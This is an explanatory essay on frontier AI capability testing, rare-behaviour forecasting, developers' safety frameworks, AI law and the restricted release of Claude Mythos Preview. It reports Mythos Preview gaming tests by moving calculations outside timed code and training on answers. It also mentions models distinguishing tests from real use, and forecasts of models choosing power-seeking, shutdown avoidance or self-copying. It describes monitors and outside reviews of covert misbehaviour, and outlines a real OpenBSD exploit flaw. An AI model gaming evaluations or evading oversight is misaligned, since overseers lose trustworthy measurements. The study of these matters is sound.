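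METR had raised much the same objection to Anthropic's February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Opus 4.6 had already saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR added that the report had missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it.

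METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, namely METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that anyone had used the model to automate a key field of research. The absence of such reports is evidence only when the public can use the model. A company that keeps its strongest model private therefore lacks this evidence for the model on which its own tests are weakest.

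By August, Anthropic had such a model, which it called Model 2 and did not plan to release. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios).

Anthropic had meanwhile built a harder test, CoBench, which asks a model to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. According to thezvi, Mythos Preview found 54.8% of the causes, a later model called Mythos 5 found 50.3%, and Model 2 found 62.8%. The comparison is a little unfair to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic left out problems that this model already diagnosed reliably. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%, so CoBench again gives the company some early warning. Model 2 is about 22 points below that mark, and two more gains as large as the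 one from Mythos 5 to Model 2 would take a model past it.

On Anthropic's index of general capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates with about a month of progress. thezvi guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't train it in a wide range of skills. If so, a developer watching only the index would have missed most of the improvement in the ability it was worried about.

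Other fields have the same difficulty to different degrees. When Anthropic finished Mythos Preview, no public benchmark for writing exploits was hard enough for it, so the company had the model try to find and exploit unknown flaws in real software. The helpful-only version of a later model, Mythos 5.1, scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation on a test of running influence campaigns, but the test appeared saturated and relied on simulation. In biology, expert red-teaming can still measure progress because no tester has given the top rating. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports a consensus that Mythos 5.1 is not a world-leading expert, although some testers compared it to a knowledgeable specialist.

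### Why tests underestimate models

Weak elicitation is the most common reason a model scores too low. On Anthropic's code task, for example, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard supporting software, just short of the eight-hour mark. With experimental software, the same model, with unchanged weights, achieved a 427-fold speed-up, far above the 40-hour mark. A developer that tried only the standard software would have placed the model in the wrong category.

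Ordinary mistakes have a similar effect. Anthropic found that its testing software had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text even when they could handle a million. It retested Opus 4.6, and the corrected scores didn't change its earlier conclusions. Lack of time can also lead testers to underestimate a model. An outside group asked Mythos Preview to rediscover five insights from an unpublished research project, and it found four, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The group had time for only a limited number of experiments, so the result is a minimum.

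A model may also score below its ability because it refuses or makes little effort. To check for this in Opus 4.6, Anthropic drew 1,000 records of dangerous-capability tests from four versions of the model: two partly trained checkpoints, the final one and a helpful-only one. It used another model to look for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and unhelpful answers, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Other errors make a model seem more capable than it is. In one test, Mythos Preview moved its calculations outside the timed part of the program, and in another it trained on the answers. Anthropic excluded these attempts.

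How hard a developer should try to draw out a model's abilities in testing depends on how hard others will try. Google DeepMind warns that others may put much more effort into this than the company puts into assessing the risk, so it wants its tests to be conservative. It makes an exception for the ability to do AI research, because it doesn't expect any outsider to work harder at drawing out that ability than its own staff. A company can learn a lot about this ability by watching its own progress.

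Weak elicitation also reduces the early-warning margin. If the tests in the invented example miss 10 points of real ability, a model that scores 49 has a true level of 59. Its score does not trigger the alarm, and the developer has 11 points of margin left instead of the 21 it believes it has.

Even a perfect test before release can't measure what people will later add through better elicitation. In an Anthropic survey, four of 18 staff gave Mythos Preview a 50% chance of matching an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its supporting software. On ExploitBench, one model from outside Anthropic gained full control in 2 of 41 cases, but only with its owner's private software. An attacker who built equivalent software could get the same result from a model that had failed the standard test.

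Google DeepMind's 2024 framework dealt with this by counting any ability that a model could gain through reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and tools, which makes part of the test a forecast. If users could add 12 points to a model that scores 60, the developer in the example should treat the model as already past the threshold of 70. But the developer has to estimate those 12 points from results with earlier models, and the experimental software for Opus 4.6 shows how far off such an estimate can be.

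Models are also getting better at telling tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave after release.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Tests can also miss rare failures because they use far fewer queries than a model receives after release. A typical test contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model answers billions a day. If one query in a million gets past a model's safeguards, a test with a thousand queries will almost certainly not include one.

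*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate this risk from a small test. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one another time. The researchers therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and would almost always look safe in an ordinary test with one answer per query.

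The method concentrates on the most dangerous queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Q(1,000), for example, is roughly what a developer should expect from the worst of 1,000 queries. Under fairly general conditions, the extreme values in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. To use it, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

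s = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. In the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should then fall along a straight line. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to queries rarer than any they tested. Converted back into probabilities, the line becomes

−ln Q(n) = K·n^(−c)

where K and c are constants from the fit. The formula has the same shape as the one OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's programming score, with the number of queries in place of training compute.

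Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The worst has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the tenth worst, which marks the top 1%, has a probability of 0.01%. When n grows tenfold, −ln Q therefore falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or to 75% of its previous size. The forecast below assumes that this pattern continues.

| Number of queries | −ln Q(n) | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
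| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5.4% |

Among a million queries, the developer should expect at least one to get a harmful answer about once in every 18 attempts, even though no query in its test did so more than once in a thousand attempts.

From the same curve, a developer can estimate how many queries exceed a chosen level. In the example, about one in 100,000 has an elicitation probability above 2%. It can also estimate the chance that at least one answer in the whole period of use is harmful:

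1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance that at least one query succeeds can be high even if each query is nearly safe. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of success, it is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They had a helpful-only model write 100,000 queries for each. In most of the experiments, they calculated the probability that the target model would produce a specific harmful answer word for word, because this doesn't require generating thousands of answers. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and compared the forecasts with the actual worst case.

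The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* presents as its main result the 86% figure for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error, however, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Most forecasts were much closer than that, so a minority must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. For a safety team, the reduction in underestimates may matter more than the smaller average error, because an underestimate could lead it to release a model too soon.

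A harmful answer can take many forms, so the probability of one exact wording understates the danger. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a keyword that signaled harm. The method's average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. When no query in a small test had produced a harmful answer more than half the time, the method was right 75% of the time about whether any query would do so in wider use. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether to release a model.

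The researchers also looked at harmful choices by the model itself. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that assigned the model different jobs and personalities, and asked it two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for the bell curve. However, a forecast matters most when the small test has found no instructions that make the model choose the harmful option. In those cases the advantage was much smaller, with an error of 0.14 against 0.18 for the bell curve. It is also doubtful that a choice between two written options reliably predicts what a model would do with real tools.

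The longest forecasts in the study covered three orders of magnitude. A forecast from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would cover six, and the researchers had no way to check one that long. Over that range, small changes in the slope change the forecast a lot. In the invented example, if −ln Q fell to 80% of its size with each tenfold increase in queries, rather than 75%, the forecast for the worst of a billion queries would be 16% instead of 29%.

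A more serious limit is that the test queries and the real ones came from the same source. The method predicts what happens when people ask more of the same questions. It doesn't cover attackers who study the model's refusals and adapt, or users who find a new purpose for the model or connect it to new tools. It also can't identify a danger that the testers haven't defined, because they need to know what counts as harmful before measuring its probability. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep measuring after release, using real queries to update the curve and estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk. That would help with gradual changes in use, if the model is still on the developer's servers.

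## Written conditions for holding a model back

Most frontier developers have published safety frameworks that set out in advance part of what they will do about a model's test results. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre for AI policy.

### Danger without enough protection

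The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described the basic rule in 2023. A developer names levels of risk beforehand, commits to specific measures at each level, and stands ready to pause development or release if the measures aren't in place. It therefore holds a model back when two things are true at once:

ability ≥ threshold, and safeguards < the standard for that threshold

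A dangerous ability alone is almost never the condition for holding a model back. METR also found this when it compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Developers commit to halting development if an ability emerges before they can put suitable protections in place. Anthropic used similar reasoning in August 2026, after OpenAI had paused some training, when it maintained that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

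Under the rule, a developer can release a model if it shows that the model is below the threshold or builds good enough safeguards. Safeguards take time to build, so early warning matters. If they take eight months and the developer's forecasts give it five months' notice, it has to hold the model for three months. With a year's notice, it would not have to delay the release.

### Where OpenAI draws its lines

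OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of its three categories.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps someone with basic technical training make a known weapon | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish using connected equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
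| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, which OpenAI would infer from a superhuman research agent or from progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

OpenAI can release a model that reaches its High capability threshold only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. It must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

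The self-improvement category is looser at High, where OpenAI requires only better security. OpenAI released its first public model at that level, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a fivefold speed-up in progress, far above Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which is a doubling. OpenAI later said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

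Some thresholds have a fixed reference point. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice weapon-maker against the tools available in 2021, and how much it helps researchers against their work in 2024. A model that meets a threshold therefore meets it even if a rival's model can do the same things.

An internal panel of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, receives one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger protections or different conditions of release. Under the framework, its recommendations should be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. The company's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. A board committee oversees the process. Outsiders test a model only if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

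Much in these rules depends on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the structure of the 2025 text but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment", because it doesn't set out how sure OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in a test of cyberattack requests using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), the model Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for the previous model. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made five would have a 36% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI adds filters and monitoring that should stop many of these attacks. But the framework sets no minimum figure, either for refusals or for all the safeguards together, that a model has to reach before release.

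### OpenAI's rule for Critical models, before and after

OpenAI's earlier rule was more definite. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, had four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI scored each model before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was High or lower.

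The 2025 version dropped the second score along with the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no practical part in its work. The Safety Advisory Group now judges directly whether the safeguards are sufficient. This separates the assessment of what a model can do from the assessment of how well OpenAI has protected it. It also removes the fixed number of levels by which safeguards had to lower a Critical model's score before release.

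The older framework would not necessarily have stopped Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and released two days later. OpenAI would have assigned the second score itself, and might have decided that the safeguards lowered Astra's rating to Medium. But it would have had to publish and defend that claim.

The 2023 framework also had a separate category for dangers that nobody had yet identified. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that the new approach is to revise the framework once such a danger becomes known, which defeats the purpose of preparing for unknown dangers.

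OpenAI had expected to update the 2025 framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that level for Astra. Eleven days later, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework. But it still used the 2025 definition of Critical when it released Astra, and in late September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

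OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model, but the 2025 text can be read in two ways. OpenAI paused the Astra work that didn't meet its stricter controls and let some of the rest continue. Just before the release, it described the protections it thought a Critical model needed against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. If that description and the August controls count as specifying a standard, OpenAI can argue that it complied. A reader who took the text to require a complete stop, followed by a new published standard, would disagree. This ambiguity is a serious weakness in a rule for the most dangerous models.

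### Anthropic gives up its pause commitment

Anthropic's original framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, tied levels of model ability to required protections called AI Safety Levels. As GovAI recounts, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, has separate parts for recommendations to the whole industry, a roadmap of Anthropic's own safety goals, and regular Risk Reports. The reports come out every three to six months and cover four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the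 analysis, but its duty to hold a model back is much weaker.

According to *Time*'s *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), the policy still commits Anthropic to delay development if its leaders believe both that the company leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. If three companies are within a few months of one another, each may decide that it isn't far enough ahead to have to wait.

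Anthropic argues for the change on the grounds that the world becomes less safe if one developer stops while its rivals continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the drafting, gives further reasons, including that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. The essay also concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had committed to pausing even if its rivals did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

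Readers disputed this account in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One quoted an earlier explanation of such commitments, which promised to delay development "if needed" until the protections were ready. The commenter accepted that this wasn't an explicit promise to pause unilaterally, but thought it would be odd to infer an exception if other companies continued development. The same explanation also warned that responsible developers might be bound by commitments that others ignored.

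The critics have the stronger argument about what the public had reason to expect. A commitment to pause is most useful when competitors are pressing ahead, because that is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic should have kept its commitment. A company that intends to break a promise under pressure does better to withdraw it openly beforehand. The original policy had also already had some effect outside the company. GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

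The new policy also changes how Anthropic justifies continuing to develop AI. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that the risks were low and that developing AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The benefit it cited was staying in a position to do useful things, such as informing the world about AI and making safety practices workable. Almost any competitive model would bring that benefit, so the test will probably stop Anthropic only when Anthropic judges the risk to be large.

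The four dangers in the Risk Report don't include cyberattacks. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, largely because of its hacking skills, it noted that its policy hadn't required the restriction. Later that month, Anthropic gave more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The trust can now request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers.

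### Other developers' conditions

Google DeepMind ties its conditions to critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. Under its 2025 framework, it releases a model that has reached such a level only after an internal governance body accepts a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Under its first framework, from 2024, if a model triggered a warning about its capabilities before the protections were ready, the company would pause further work or take other steps, such as running more precise tests.

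Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), which OpenAI credits as an influence on its own criteria, Meta stops developing a model it rates Critical. A model gets this rating if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned release. Meta rates a model High if it would significantly help with such an attack without fully enabling it, and keeps the model internal until the risk is reduced to Moderate.

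| Developer | Dangers covered | Condition for release | Condition for further training | Who decides | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Sufficient safeguards at High or above | At Critical, sufficient safeguards during development | Company leadership | When OpenAI thinks a release warrants them |
| Anthropic (2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by models, automated research | Published discussion of how a much stronger model changes the risk | Delay if Anthropic leads and the risk is significant | Company leadership | Reviews that the trust can request |
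| Google DeepMind (2025) | Weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Accepted safety case | Security that matches the model's level | Internal governance body | At the company's discretion |
| Meta (2025) | Cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons | Risk at Moderate or below | Stop at Critical | Senior managers | At the company's discretion |

In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that develops its own models, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI in 2025. The framework uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for risks deemed intolerable. A model below the yellow line can be released with routine precautions, and one between the two lines needs stronger protections and controlled access. The framework calls for suspending development or deployment of a model that crosses the red line. This is close to Western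 practice, and the yellow line serves the same purpose as the alarm that developers set below a threshold in testing.

### When a rival releases first

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

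The argument for this clause is that an attacker who can already use a poorly protected model gains little from a second one, so strict filters on the second would mainly hinder honest users. But the requirement to be more protective than the rival demands very little if the rival's safeguards are weak. If the rival's model blocked 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI had been blocking 99%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still meet it. Only the condition about overall risk might prevent that, and OpenAI would judge what counts as a meaningful increase.

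Small increases can also add up. Suppose a careless developer's model creates a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, and ten other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding 0.2 percentage points. Each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they double the annual risk to 4%.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much this affected the decision, so a rival's release could make OpenAI's standard easier to meet without the public acknowledgement that the clause requires.

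Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar provision. If a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the risk. It promised that if it did, it would acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3 covers rivals in an appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remains in the July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The Risk Reports assess both the risk that Anthropic adds to what other developers' systems already pose and the risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In the example above, only the second assessment would show the doubling.

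Google DeepMind stated in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The word "uniquely" in Meta's definition of "Critical" has much the same effect. Once a rival releases a model that enables some attack, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables it, so Meta could argue that its model isn't Critical. Some of OpenAI's thresholds use fixed reference dates, so rivals' releases can't loosen them, though OpenAI's safeguards can still weaken.

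### Reviews at each stage

OpenAI's more recent rules also depend on how a model behaves and what it can access. In the November 2026 account of its safety reviews, OpenAI uses different protections for research, staff use and public release. During research, when it has the least reason to trust a model's behaviour, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour once staff start using it, because the model may then have access to the internet, company messages, code and internal systems. A model could therefore be safe enough for a sealed research environment but fail the review for staff use.

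According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI introduced alignment tests for Astra that could block staff from using the model. After the tests, OpenAI restricted the model's use for a period before making it more widely available inside the company.

The rules OpenAI described in August include a condition for pausing a run partway through. Automated monitors watch all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for the company's stronger models, and alert staff if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This rule is much more precise than the one about sufficient safeguards, but it applies only to behaviour the monitors detect. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

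OpenAI also wants to use safety cases, as aviation and nuclear power already do, to set out its reasons for continuing training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documents would cover technical safeguards, working practices, and investigations of incidents in which models misbehaved.

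OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to reason about than aircraft. Safety cases are potentially stricter than capability thresholds, which require action only after somebody has recognised the danger. In a safety case, the developer has to show that a particular run is safe enough, and a developer that doesn't understand its model would fail to do so. But OpenAI's own staff write the documents and judge them. The only further checks in its November account are that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions and that the board's safety committee oversees them.

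### What the law requires

Governments have started to turn some of these promises into legal duties. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show that they comply by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined.

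The Code requires signatories to define tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and to estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. If a developer expects to reach the next tier in two years and a model gets there in six months, the developer doesn't have to hold it back just because the forecast was wrong. It must assess the new risk, and can continue development or release only if it finds the risk acceptable under criteria that it writes itself.

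From August 2026, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. These are the strongest enforcement powers in any of the rules described here, but they help less with open weights, which nobody can recall. The Commission doesn't approve models before release.

According to TensorFeed's summary, California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. A company that breaks its own published rules may therefore also break the law. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law doesn't let it block a release. The threat of penalties makes companies' promises more credible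 but also gives them a reason to write vaguer ones. Companies can also change their frameworks if they publish the new text and their reasons.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for these legal duties, the Frontier Governance Framework, which addresses the Californian and European rules. In it, OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and says that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. The new framework covers smaller disasters, defining systemic risk as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. It isn't clear whether a court would treat the promise to halt development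 at Critical as part of the framework that California requires OpenAI to follow.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but the state can't use it to stop a release in advance.

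The main federal agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Accord can't block a release, so a company that missed the December deadline could still release a new model in January.

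### Who checks that developers keep their word

In November 2026, OpenAI cited the Accord when it announced agreements with four outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

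The assessors will see far more than the public does, including unreleased models and training records. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. thezvi, who describes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but considers the access far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. For example, the assessors have no access to the company's internal Slack messages.

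Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo can speak to and can withhold information on grounds of security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms, arguing that the arrangement lets the company hide whatever it wants.

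None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, a more basic gap that thezvi also identifies. METR might discover that a model misbehaved during training, but nobody has asked it to determine whether OpenAI should then have stopped the run. Transluce may come closer to addressing that question in early 2027, when it and OpenAI plan to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks that would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

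## What developers did when they found dangerous abilities

The best-known early case of a developer withholding a model predates safety frameworks. In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released the others in stages, ending with the largest in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

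OpenAI based that nine-month delay on a guess about how people would use fluent text, whereas by 2026 developers were withholding models that had already written working attacks.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic got its first warning about Mythos Preview during training, when early results suggested that the model would be very capable in general. Anthropic was concerned enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. It wanted assurance that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after the review.

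The warning wasn't specifically about hacking, and Anthropic hadn't set out to build a hacking model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the skill emerged from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. As late as March, the company wrote that its previous model, Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The researchers describe about a month of hacking tests before the 7 April announcement, so staff were probably already using the model when Anthropic learned how well it could attack software.

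For these tests, the researchers put the model in an environment cut off from the internet, with a program's source code and a short request to find a security flaw. They ran many copies at once. To keep the copies from all finding the same flaw, they had the model rank the program's files by how likely each was to contain one, then assigned each copy a different file. A copy could run the program, test its ideas and write an attack as proof. Another copy then judged whether the reported flaw was real and important.

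One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiver acknowledges which ranges of bytes have arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of each range but not the start, which by itself was usually harmless. A second mistake could make the system write to an invalid memory address, but only if the start of the range was both below one number and above another. This seemingly impossible condition could be met because OpenBSD compared the numbers using 32-bit arithmetic, which wraps around like an old car's mileage counter. A start about two billion bytes away passed both checks, so an attacker could crash the machine remotely. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

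Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute both compared the new model with Opus 4.6. The first three rows of the table come from Anthropic and the last two from the institute.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Crashes at the two mildest levels, in about 1,000 open-source projects | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
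| Complete takeovers of programs in the same projects | 0 | 10 |
| Average steps completed in a simulated network attack | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Simulated attacks completed | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The Firefox test used flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found, so it measured only how well a model could turn a flaw into an attack. Mythos Preview gained partial control in 29 further cases. In the test on open-source projects, Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many mild crashes as Opus 4.6, but it took complete control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. A developer extrapolating from the mild crashes would have expected a moderate improvement.

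The institute estimates that the simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In *How good is Mythos?*, pointestimate argues that the result doesn't imply a large jump, because Opus 4.6 was already very close to finishing. The small number of attempts supports this caution. If the two models were equally good and three of their 20 combined attempts succeeded, there would be about a one in ten chance that all three successes came from Mythos Preview.

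However, the simulation contains outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so it mostly tests how well a model exploits ordinary weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* warns against confusing finding flaws with developing exploits for them, two skills that Anthropic mentioned together. The evidence for a jump in ability is strongest for developing exploits, which Opus 4.6 could hardly do.

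The institute's simulation also had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation, which included industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems.

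On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Anthropic wanted to let defenders fix the most important systems before models with similar abilities became widespread. At the time, more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched, and anyone with unrestricted access could have used the model to look for them.

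Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision, as a footnote in the system card confirms. The company judged the catastrophic risks covered by the policy to be low, and it believed that the risk from new biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if the model were generally released.

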